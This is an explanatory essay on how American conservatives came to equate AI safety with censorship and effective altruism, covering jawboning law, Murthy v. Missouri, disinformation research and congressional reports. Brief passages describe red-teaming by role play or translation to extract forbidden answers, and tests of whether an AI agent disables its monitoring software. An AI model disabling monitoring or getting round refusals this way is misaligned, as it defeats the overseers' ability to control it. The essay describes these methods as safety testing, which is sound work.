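# How American conservatives came to identify AI safety with censorship and effective altruism

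## Three kinds of work called "safety" and the charges made against them

AI safety, in its broadest sense, is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Since 2023, a number of American conservatives, venture investors and Trump administration officials have argued that people who work on AI safety want to censor speech, or that they serve effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. A 2026 newsletter essay, Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, makes most of this argument. It divides "doomers", a mostly hostile word for people who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe, into a camp of Bay Area effective altruists and a corporate camp around Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot. The essay claims that both camps want a "Trust and Safety" system for AI like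 the one social media companies ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which it describes as censorship approved by the Biden administration. It warns that once these camps control the rules, they could make it impossible for anyone else to compete.

The argument covers three lines of work with different histories: trust and safety, AI ethics, and catastrophic-risk work. Treating them as one project with one motive conflates them, though with some basis, since they share tools and vocabulary. How much of an accusation is accurate tends to depend on which of the three the critic means.

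### Who does what

Trust and safety is the work internet companies do to write and enforce rules on what users may post or generate. The rules cover fraud, harassment, child sexual abuse material, terrorist recruitment and, much more contentiously, false claims about elections and medicine. Users or software flag posts, and reviewers, many of them contractors, check each one against the rules and leave it up, label it, limit its spread or remove it. Companies pay for this work themselves because advertisers and most users avoid sites full of abuse. They now have a legal reason to do it as well. According to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, pressure from American conservatives and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 turned an idealistic field into a compliance job.

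AI ethics is research and policy on bias, discrimination, privacy and other harms of AI systems already in use. People in the field work at universities, advocacy groups and the "responsible AI" teams of technology companies, and their funding comes from university budgets, research grants, foundations and the companies themselves. A researcher might test a program that ranks job applicants by giving it pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, then measuring whether the scores change with the race or sex the name suggests. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the field to studies of algorithmic bias, critical theory and the sociology of science, and describes it as concerned with whoever bears the heaviest burdens now.

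Catastrophic-risk work aims to prevent mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Technical teams at the large AI companies do much of it, alongside nonprofit groups, academics and government testing institutes. The companies and governments pay for their own staff, and philanthropies pay for much of the rest. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that groups with ties to EA have been spending on this work for years. A tester might ask a model laboratory questions about a dangerous pathogen and have a biologist judge whether the answers would help an amateur. Another might put an AI agent on a simulated company network and check whether the agent disables its monitoring software.

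Bristow and colleagues think the second and third fields differ fundamentally over how likely AI is to escape human control. Researchers on catastrophic risk generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers tend to put the chance of that near zero for the foreseeable future. The two groups have argued for years about this and about the word "safety". Some people use "AI safety" only for catastrophic risk. Bristow and colleagues object that this implies a biased police algorithm isn't a safety issue for the people it harms. Others use the term for any effort to make AI less harmful, so a senator who hears it may think of a bioweapons test or a rule about slurs.

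### The machinery they share

The three kinds of work overlap most in chatbots. A developer has to decide what its chatbot should refuse to do, and it uses the same tools to enforce every kind of refusal.

The first kind of safety work happens during training. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model will continue a racist tirade as readily as a cake recipe. Staff then write example answers, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer the raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. (In Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, using a written list of principles.) Refusals learned this way can't be traced to a specific line of code.

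A filter is a program, separate from the chatbot, that reads the user's request or the draft answer and scores it, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to fall in a forbidden category. The company blocks anything that scores above a threshold it picks. A threshold of 0.3 stops more dangerous requests than one of 0.8 but also more innocent ones, so the company has to choose which mistake to make more often. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other models try to extract forbidden answers through role play, translation or a chain of harmless-looking questions. Developers turn the successful attacks into new training examples.

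Suppose one user asks a chatbot for instructions to make a nerve agent and another asks for a joke about an ethnic group. The developer may have listed both requests in the same policy document, had the same raters reward a polite refusal, and installed the same type of filter, so both users may read nearly the same apology. But the reasons for the two refusals have little in common, and someone can consistently want the first and despise the second. A working recipe could kill thousands of people who never used the chatbot, and one leak is enough, so a developer can defend a very low threshold for refusing, even if it annoys many chemistry students. The joke is legal speech in the United States. Any harm it does depends on who tells it to whom, and a single joke that slips through matters little, while an over-strict filter imposes the developer's taste on millions of people.

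Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* describes Anthropic's guardrails as a sophisticated "content moderation system" and the company's real product as equipment for automated censorship. The article is right about capability, since a developer who can train a model to withhold dangerous instructions can also train it to withhold an argument, and an outsider can't easily tell the motive from one refusal. Its claim about purpose needs evidence of what the models actually refuse. The article lists topics on which they supposedly balk, such as voter ID laws and climate policy, and tests of political bias can at least check that list.

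Large parts of each field also don't use this machinery. Guarding a model's files against theft doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and neither does studying its internal computations for signs of deception or conducting the résumé audit.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

EA grew out of an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that one ought to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so one also ought to give up comparable comforts to save a child abroad. An AFP explainer, carried in October 2026 by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes two organizations built on the idea. Two finance professionals founded GiveWell in 2007 to measure what charities achieve. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can to encourage people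 to donate at least 10 percent of their income. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told Yascha Mounk that the core of the movement is a question about how to do the most good with one's time or money. He considers what follows from that question the disputable part.

Effective altruism has come to focus on three large causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. The case for working on AI rests on the expected number of lives saved. About eight billion people are alive, so an action that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which compares well with most charities if the estimate is anywhere near right. Part of the movement also holds that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority, a view called longtermism. Counting everyone who might yet be born makes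 the figure vastly larger. The argument is weakest on the probability, which nobody can measure the way GiveWell measures deaths from malaria.

According to The Standard, effective altruism also absorbed much from rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far smarter than people might kill everyone. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because of this concern. They are an easy target for Republicans. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of members leaned left, about 69 percent were men and the average age was 32.

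### Two factions of the right

The tech right consists of investors and executives allied with the Trump administration who favour fast AI development and light regulation. Its best-known figure is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. The White House unveiled its AI policy plan in July 2025 at a live podcast event that *All-In* co-hosted (Fortune, 2025).

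The populist right distrusts large technology companies and often favours restraints on AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have undone her state's new protections for children. Populists can fear censorship as much as the tech right does. The America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for both shielding children from AI and preventing censorship. A writer in The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative outlet, sees the public as caught between Big Tech and the institutions that want to regulate it.

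### The four charges

*Safety is censorship.* On *All-In* in November 2026, days after Democrats won the midterm elections, Sacks described how he expected AI safety regulation to lead to censorship. Congress would create a federal department of AI, and the most capable models would need its approval before release. Regulators would then attach conditions, which would turn out to concern "disinformation and misinformation". He says the same happened with the pressure on social media companies during COVID. Vice President JD Vance made a similar forecast at Samford University after the election. He said that without new legislation, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship problem in American history, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*.

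The early steps of Sacks's sequence are plausible. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) sets his remarks beside two proposals. The platform of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, calls for an agency with power to block releases. A bipartisan bill, still under negotiation with the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz taking part, would let the government stop unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The last step is a guess about how officials would use such a power. None of the federal proposals, as Freedom Bunker describes them, covers the opinions a model may express. The closest support for that step is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Sacks has said raises First Amendment concerns, but that state law grew out of AI ethics rather than work on catastrophic risk. The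 worry is also not limited to one party. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics of the White House fear the Trump administration would itself use model licensing for censorship.

Some people do connect the fields. Dossier's *The ‘Trust and Safety’ Regime Wants Its Power Back* points to Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, a political group active on AI safety that had raised $11.7 million. In 2025 Thomas lamented that "oligarchs" had dismantled trust and safety teams and called for government regulation. This is decent evidence about one organiser and her group, but very little evidence about people who test what models know about pathogens.

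One charge is that safety is an EA project. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) and likened its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Pentagon officials made similar claims the same month. The charge rests partly on money and jobs, which anyone can trace, and partly on inferring the work's purpose from who pays for it. Bristow and colleagues record the standard reply, that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other beliefs of the people who first worried about it. That answers an attack on the ideas, but not a complaint that one movement holds too large a share of the positions in government and companies where policy is settled.

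*Safety is doomerism.* Critics who make this charge say the danger is imaginary or wildly exaggerated. Scribner reported that in September 2026 Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". According to Roytburg (2025), Sacks had earlier blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked donors, a claim that combines this charge with the previous one. Whether the forecasts are wrong and whether somebody manufactured the fear are separate questions. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which shows that the worry is widespread but doesn't answer either question.

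Critics charge that *safety is regulatory capture*, meaning that firms bend regulation to serve themselves. Testing and paperwork cost roughly the same for a giant as for a start-up, so a company with billions in revenue may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sacks repeated his claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is pursuing this strategy. The radio host Erick Erickson argues in *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before freely available models catch up. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes an earlier accusation by Sacks that the company was trying to use regulatory capture to force "woke AI" on the public. Critics use that term for models they say favour progressive views.

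The last two charges are in tension, because a doomer believes the warnings, while a firm seeking regulatory capture only needs other people to believe them. Vance leaned toward calling the companies insincere when he suggested that their requests for regulation might be a "Trojan Horse". Dossier grants that most doomers are sincere but argues that sincere and commercial motives both put the same small group in control. That position is consistent, but it makes the charge hard to refute, since neither honest belief nor self-interest would count against it.

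Many of the people making these charges are not conservatives. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), a scornful piece about the vice president, notes that many critics see AI executives' pleas for regulation as a way to lock in their own position. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes the companies' professed enthusiasm for safety rules in 2023 as a fickle promise. Some AI ethics researchers have attacked EA as harshly as Sankar has. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US and wants an international treaty to halt frontier AI development, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic, and accused a prominent writer on AI risk of regulatory capture. In November 2026 several leaders of catastrophic-risk organisations,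 including Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* reported the split and concluded that both sides still want to take power from ordinary people.

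## "Censorship": the campaign against disinformation research

Sacks and Vance base their prediction that AI rules will lead to censorship on what happened to social media during the pandemic. That history partly supports them, since White House officials did pressure Facebook over COVID posts in 2021, sometimes crudely. But critics went on to apply the word "censorship" to university research, to lists of posts that private groups sent to the platforms, and to content moderation in general, and the evidence that these were censorship is much weaker.

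### What the First Amendment forbids

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a social media company can delete a post for any reason, much as a newspaper can reject a letter, without this being censorship in the constitutional sense. That changes when an official forces the company to delete it. The grey area is usually called jawboning, in which officials informally press a private company to restrict speech that the government could not itself ban. Some jawboning is legal, because officials may argue for their views like anyone else.

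The Supreme Court set a limit on informal government pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to impose formal penalties, but it lost because a distributor could reasonably read its notices as threats.

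In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator. According to the NRA's complaint, which the justices had to take as true at that stage, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that her department would go easy on their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously agreed that this, if it happened, was unconstitutional. It made no difference that the NRA's insurance programmes broke state law, or that Vullo had offered leniency rather than threatening a fine. A plaintiff has to allege conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech.

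According to the Congressional Research Service, several appeals courts weigh four factors to decide whether an official is persuading or coercing: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An official who tells Facebook that a post about vaccines is false and asks for its removal is persuading. One who adds that the Justice Department is looking into Facebook's acquisitions is probably coercing. It is harder to decide when, for example, an aide asks politely twenty times while the president talks in public about changing the liability law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists in court, urged the justices not to draw the line so broadly that it chilled legitimate speech.

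### From the Twitter Files to the science budget

Missouri and Louisiana started the legal fight in May 2022 by suing dozens of federal officials and agencies over posts that platforms had restricted. The dispute became much better known after Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and gave a handful of journalists, including Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, access to its internal emails and chat logs. They began publishing excerpts in December as the Twitter Files.

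The first batch concerned Twitter's decision, three weeks before the 2020 election, to block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Taibbi wrote then that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the decision. Later batches included FBI emails listing accounts that the bureau thought might be breaking Twitter's rules, and similar messages from academic groups.

The Election Integrity Partnership drew the most criticism. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied abuse of online platforms, set it up in 2020 with the University of Washington, the analytics firm Graphika and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council. Students and analysts watched for false claims about voting, logged each one, and sent the platforms links to some of them. In 2021 a successor, the Virality Project, did the same for claims about vaccines.

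In January 2023 the new Republican majority in the House created a Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio. Taibbi and Shellenberger testified before it in March, and Shellenberger called what they had found a "censorship industrial complex". The phrase caught on, and agencies, universities, nonprofits and companies that had exchanged emails now looked like parts of one system. Two years later, the journalist Weingarten (2025) made the case to a Senate committee, citing the Missouri lawsuit, reports from two House committees and the Twitter Files.

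Jordan subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023 for its correspondence with the government and the platforms. In May, America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued researchers at the Observatory and their partners on behalf of Jill Hines, a health activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs a news website. Both were already plaintiffs in the Missouri case.

Other critics targeted the federal funding for this research. In 2021 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a grant programme called Track F to develop tools that help people judge what to trust online. Richardson (2024), a reporter, told Jordan's subcommittee that the agency had spent $38.8 million on "misinformation" work since Biden took office, a figure she took from a November 2022 report by an advocacy group, the Foundation for Freedom Online. Senator Ted Cruz had already raised the subject at an October 2023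 hearing, where he pressed the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, on grants that included a project to support journalists who suffer online harassment. Cruz called it "taxpayer funded therapy for left-wing journalists", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*. Panchanathan replied that his agency did not engage in censorship. That December the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) sent him a letter that named eight researchers at six universities and asked for every document relating to any of them since 2018.

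Jordan's subcommittee published a report on Track F in February 2024 and subpoenaed the NSF hours later, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The report accused the agency of paying for AI-powered "censorship and propaganda tools" and, as The College Fix recounts, named teams at Michigan, Wisconsin-Madison and MIT. These tools were meant to help people find and assess posts, and the dispute did not yet concern what chatbots might refuse to say.

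The report's most damaging quotation came from notes for a pitch by the Michigan team, which had offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". It shows that at least one team expected companies to use its work in deciding what to take down, but it doesn't show that the NSF chose which posts to remove. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the MIT project's researchers received $750,000 and singled out rural and indigenous communities, veterans and older adults as especially vulnerable to misinformation. That is perhaps condescending, but unlike the Michigan team's work, the project was meant to teach people to check claims, which doesn't remove anything from the internet.

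Jordan's staff also accused the agency of a cover-up, citing a "media strategy" that included blacklisting unfriendly outlets as a possibility. An NSF spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that someone had drawn up the strategy against official policy and without the leadership's knowledge, and that it was not in use. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2024), three senior Democrats on the House science committee dismissed the whole report as a "baseless partisan attack" without addressing the Michigan pitch, and said that researchers, some of them students, had received death threats.

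### What *Murthy v. Missouri* decided

Missouri and Louisiana won the early rulings in their suit. On 4 July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies and scores of officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech, and an appeals court upheld a narrower order. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that the defendants caused and that a court order would fix.

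The plaintiffs had asked for an injunction, which governs future conduct. So Justice Amy Coney Barrett required them to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one of them because of something at least one defendant did. Past censorship mattered only as a guide to what would happen next. (Had they sued for damages, she wrote, tracing the past injuries would have been "the whole ball game".)

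Barrett then went through the plaintiffs one at a time. Three doctors complained of restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but cited White House messages to Facebook. Hoft blamed the FBI for a Twitter penalty that his own declaration traced to a rule against posting intimate images without consent. Hines had the best case, but Facebook had begun restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and those contacts had mostly stopped by the time she sued.

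The majority also thought the lower courts had misread the record. The district judge had written of a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the underlying emails concerned an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told an official where to report similar problems.

The Court did not decide whether any official's pressure amounted to coercion. Barrett expressly took no view on the appeals court's test for when government pressure turns a company's decision into the state's, and she accepted that officials had played a role in some moderation choices. FIRE's case page on *Murthy v. Missouri* describes the justices as sidestepping the question. Free Press' *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024) reads far too much into the decision by presenting it as an endorsement of the government's duty to protect the public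 from misinformation. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded instead that "backdoor censorship" had become much harder to challenge. He has a point, because users rarely know who asked for a post to come down, and officials may have stopped making such requests by the time a lawsuit turns up the emails.

### The argument and its weak link

Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who was one of the three doctors in the case and later ran the National Institutes of Health, summarized the critics' argument in a tweet. According to Mind Matters (2024), he wrote that the government was using research agencies to "launder" censorship by funding work on misinformation and having the researchers pass its demands on to the platforms. The critics argued that this was state censorship because officials funded or contacted the researchers, who flagged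 posts that the platforms then removed.

Officials did fund and contact researchers. The Election Integrity Partnership consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect elections. Stanford and the University of Washington later shared a $3 million NSF grant, but it came in 2021, after the election project was over. An NSF grant is also weak evidence of what any official wanted, since the agency says it pays for about a quarter of all federally funded basic research at universities, a figure that The Federalist's *After Trump’s Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025) repeats.

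The researchers did flag posts, though far fewer than the campaign suggested. Taibbi claimed that the Election Integrity Partnership had got nearly 22 million tweets labelled as misinformation, but that was roughly the number the researchers had collected for analysis. They had sent the platforms fewer than 5,000 links. The Virality Project is harder to defend. One of its messages to Twitter, published in the Twitter Files, listed true stories of vaccine side effects among content that might promote hesitancy. Stanford replied that the project had never asked Twitter to remove such stories. Even on Stanford's account, the researchers were discussing accurate speech with a company that could suppress it, and someone could find that alarming without thinking it illegal.

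The partnership's final report found that platforms acted on 35 percent of the links it sent, mostly by labelling them, and removed 13 percent. The majority in *Murthy* noted that platforms also turned down the White House on several occasions, saying that a post it had flagged broke no rule. Platforms had been moderating health claims for years; in 2018, Facebook was already removing false stories about measles and polio vaccines.

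Most of the critics' individual claims are at least partly right, but they don't establish that the state was responsible for censorship. A private researcher who reports a post is exercising free speech, and so is a company that decides what to publish. The state is responsible only if an official directed the researcher or threatened the company. Instead of showing this, critics usually treated the whole network as one actor, and Barrett faulted the appeals court for doing the same.

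There is much better evidence that the White House pressured Facebook directly, without involving the researchers. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Murthy* quotes emails from the spring of 2021. Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, sent Facebook an email with the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Andy Slavitt, an adviser on the pandemic, told the company that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Facebook apologised and promised to remove groups that spread sensational claims about vaccine risks, though it acknowledged that the personal stories in them were often true. When Facebook said that a Tucker Carlson video doubting the Johnson & Johnson vaccine broke no rule and that it would only limit the video's reach, Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Meanwhile, White House spokespeople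 were raising the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

Under the four factors, this looks a good deal like coercion. The tone was hostile, the White House had influence over laws that Facebook feared, and the company behaved as if it felt threatened. But the emails don't contain an explicit bargain like the one the NRA described.

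In August 2024, two months after the ruling, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported Alito's account in a letter to Jordan. He wrote that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months to censor COVID content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not having spoken out, but said that the decisions were Meta's own. Jordan had threatened him with contempt of Congress the year before, which is a reason for some caution, but the emails support his claim of pressure.

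It is less clear how much the pressure changed what Facebook did. Alito cites a Facebook executive who said the company removed posts about a laboratory origin for the virus partly because of pressure from the administration "and others". Alito dates the policy to February 2021, after tense conversations with the new White House. Barrett says Facebook announced its wider COVID rules early that month, before the White House contacted the company. They seem to be describing the same change, and they can't both be right about its cause.

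The exchanges with Flaherty and Slavitt make a strong case against jawboning, but we can learn very little from them about disinformation research, because none of the exchanges depended on a grant or a university.

### Closures, cancelled grants and visas

The researchers faced consequences before any court had ruled against them. Platformer reported in June 2024 that Stanford was winding down the Internet Observatory. Its founding director had already left, the university did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and legal bills had run into the millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre and said its work on child safety would continue, but the election research did not continue.

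Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In April the NSF began cancelling hundreds of grants and said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. The agency was withdrawing support from a whole subject because of what someone might do with the findings, though no scientist is entitled to a federal grant and a new administration may change what it funds.

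In December 2025 the administration turned to immigration law. Reuters reported that the State Department had told consulates to check applicants for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, for past jobs in content moderation, fact-checking, online safety and similar fields. Officers were to consider refusing anyone they found complicit in censoring protected speech in the United States. That description covers much ordinary trust and safety work. Later that month the department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. Punishing people for their part in public debate is closer to the legal meaning of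 censorship than anything in a Track F grant, although the Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection.

For *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), House Judiciary Committee staff also subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments.

The Missouri case was settled in March 2026. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish five platforms unless they suppress protected speech, and from dictating or vetoing their moderation decisions. Officials may still send the companies information and call a post false. The Free Speech Center calls the ban permanent, but the Foundation for Freedom Online says it lasts ten years. The decree adds little to what *Vullo* already prohibits, and it doesn't bind the White House, which sent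 the harshest emails. According to Particle News, an automated digest, it protects only the individual plaintiffs and officials of the two states.

Senator Eric Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general. His office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) went further, announcing that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Particle News reports that the government admitted no wrongdoing. By then the defendants had little reason to contest the plaintiffs' story, since a White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the Biden-era pressure was among that administration's "most egregious acts of corruption". The Justice Department (2026) also settled a similar suit, brought by the writer Alex Berenson, in May.

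### A method that could be reused

None of the campaign's methods were specific to elections or vaccines. It began by describing a large number of people who barely knew one another as a network, the "censorship industrial complex." The Senate letter, which listed eight names, shows how the label was applied to individuals.

The campaign next targeted federal grants. Award databases are public and almost every academic field receives some federal money, so a search is nearly certain to find something. The House Small Business Committee (2024) spent 14 months on such a search, on the theory that federally funded groups had made it harder for small firms to compete online because of the firms' lawful speech.

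The critics then treated the funded research as an act of government. This step was the weakest legally but the most effective politically, because it let them invoke the First Amendment against an academic paper. They also imposed legal costs, since a subpoena or lawsuit is expensive to answer whatever its merits. Stanford was pulling back from the research in the same month that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lost.

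AI safety was an easy next subject because critics could portray its donors, companies and government testers as a network too. The House Judiciary Committee soon demanded AI companies' correspondence with the Biden administration, and other critics began tracing effective altruist grants.

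## The House Judiciary Committee's case that AI safety is censorship

The investor Marc Andreessen argued at length that AI rules continue the censorship of social media before Congress took up the idea. Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", on his firm's website. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

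### Andreessen's two texts

Andreessen spends most of the essay arguing that AI will make people richer, healthier and better educated. He then separates two fears about it. The first is that AI will kill everyone, which he dismisses as a category error because he sees software as mathematics that people own and control, with no wants of its own. The second is that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He writes that people afraid of extinction started the AI safety movement, that people with the second, newer worry have partly taken it over, and that the founders resent this. So in June 2023 he did not treat all safety work as one project.

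Confusingly, Andreessen uses "AI safety" for the fear of extinction and "AI alignment" for the effort to prevent harmful speech. Researchers generally use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and people worried about catastrophe did most to popularise the word. A reader who accepts Andreessen's definition will think that an alignment team at OpenAI writes rules about speech.

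He then compares AI to social media, whose disputes he says he watched from a front-row seat. (He has sat on the board of Facebook's parent company since 2008.) He concedes that no platform can permit everything, since every country bans some content and almost nobody defends child pornography. But he thinks any system for restricting the worst material will grow, because government agencies and activists will keep demanding that it cover more. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", he writes. He sees the same people making the same demands of AI, and he expects that fight to matter far more, because AI is likely to become the "control layer for everything in the world". This is the essay's best point, because if most people come to get their news, schooling and medical advice through a few chatbots, whoever writes the rules for those chatbots will have more influence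 than any social media moderator ever had.

The claim of inevitability is much weaker. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far, and that he praised Twitter and Substack as exceptions to the trend. Twitter under Elon Musk had just abandoned many of its earlier moderation decisions, so restrictions don't always grow. And if every restriction ends in an authoritarian "speech dictatorship", then so does the ban on child pornography, which Andreessen accepts. He needs a way to tell which restrictions will spread, and he doesn't offer one.

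Andreessen also calls "algorithmic bias" the mathematical counterpart of hate speech in passing, and the committee's case later depended on equating the two in much the same way. The comparison fits a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but not a program that gives a résumé a lower score because it has a black-sounding name, since the harm there is a lost job and nobody has expressed an opinion.

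Andreessen (2023) dropped the June distinction four months later in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, waged "under varying names". His twelve names include sustainability, risk management and the limits of growth, as well as "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", so he treats all three kinds of safety work as names for the same campaign. He adds that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people.

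Andreessen's only argument for grouping the twelve ideas is that they are "zombie ideas", many of them derived from Communism. Each of the twelve gives somebody a reason to delay or refuse a product, but those reasons can be unrelated, as they usually are for a pathogen tester and a content moderator. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called the passage a "literal enemies list" and replied that the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then under way, was showing what happens when a company ignores risk management.

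### What committee staff alleged in December 2024

Jim Jordan's committee began its inquiry into AI with Google. In February 2024 the company stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people, after it drew racially mixed groups in historical scenes where they made no sense. Jordan wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 2 March. According to NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info on How Biden Admin* (2024), he asked for documents on how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded" with companies to censor lawful speech in AI. He also asked to interview Gemini's senior director of product and the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team.

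On 18 December 2024 the committee and its Weaponization subcommittee published an interim staff report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Weaponization committee releases sprawling 17,000-page final report*, the subcommittee had a budget of roughly $20 million, and the final report it issued that same week was 17,019 pages long, mostly transcripts of 99 closed-door interviews and depositions.

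Staff combined two allegations in the AI report: that the National Science Foundation was paying for AI tools that censor people, which they had charged before, and that the government was trying to control what AI models themselves produce. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, also combines them in an article from her office, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She writes that Americans are having to fund an "AI censorship regime" while the federal government seeks control. But a grant for a censorship tool is not evidence that officials are pressuring AI companies to change their models. A tool that finds misleading posts for a platform to delete would restrict what people say, whereas an official who asks OpenAI to make its chatbot less biased is supposedly censoring the chatbot's answers.

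Committee staff relied heavily on public policy documents, above all President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, to argue that officials were trying to control AI models. They objected to the order's language about advancing equity and preventing "algorithmic discrimination", and to federal guidance that encouraged developers to reduce harmful or biased output. They read both as an attempt to build one side's politics into the models.

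They urged Congress to keep the government from interfering in private decisions about algorithms and training data in the name of fighting misinformation or bias. They also wanted the government to stop funding research that assists censorship, avoid working with foreign bodies on AI rules that lead to censorship, and reject needless AI regulation because it gives officials leverage over companies.

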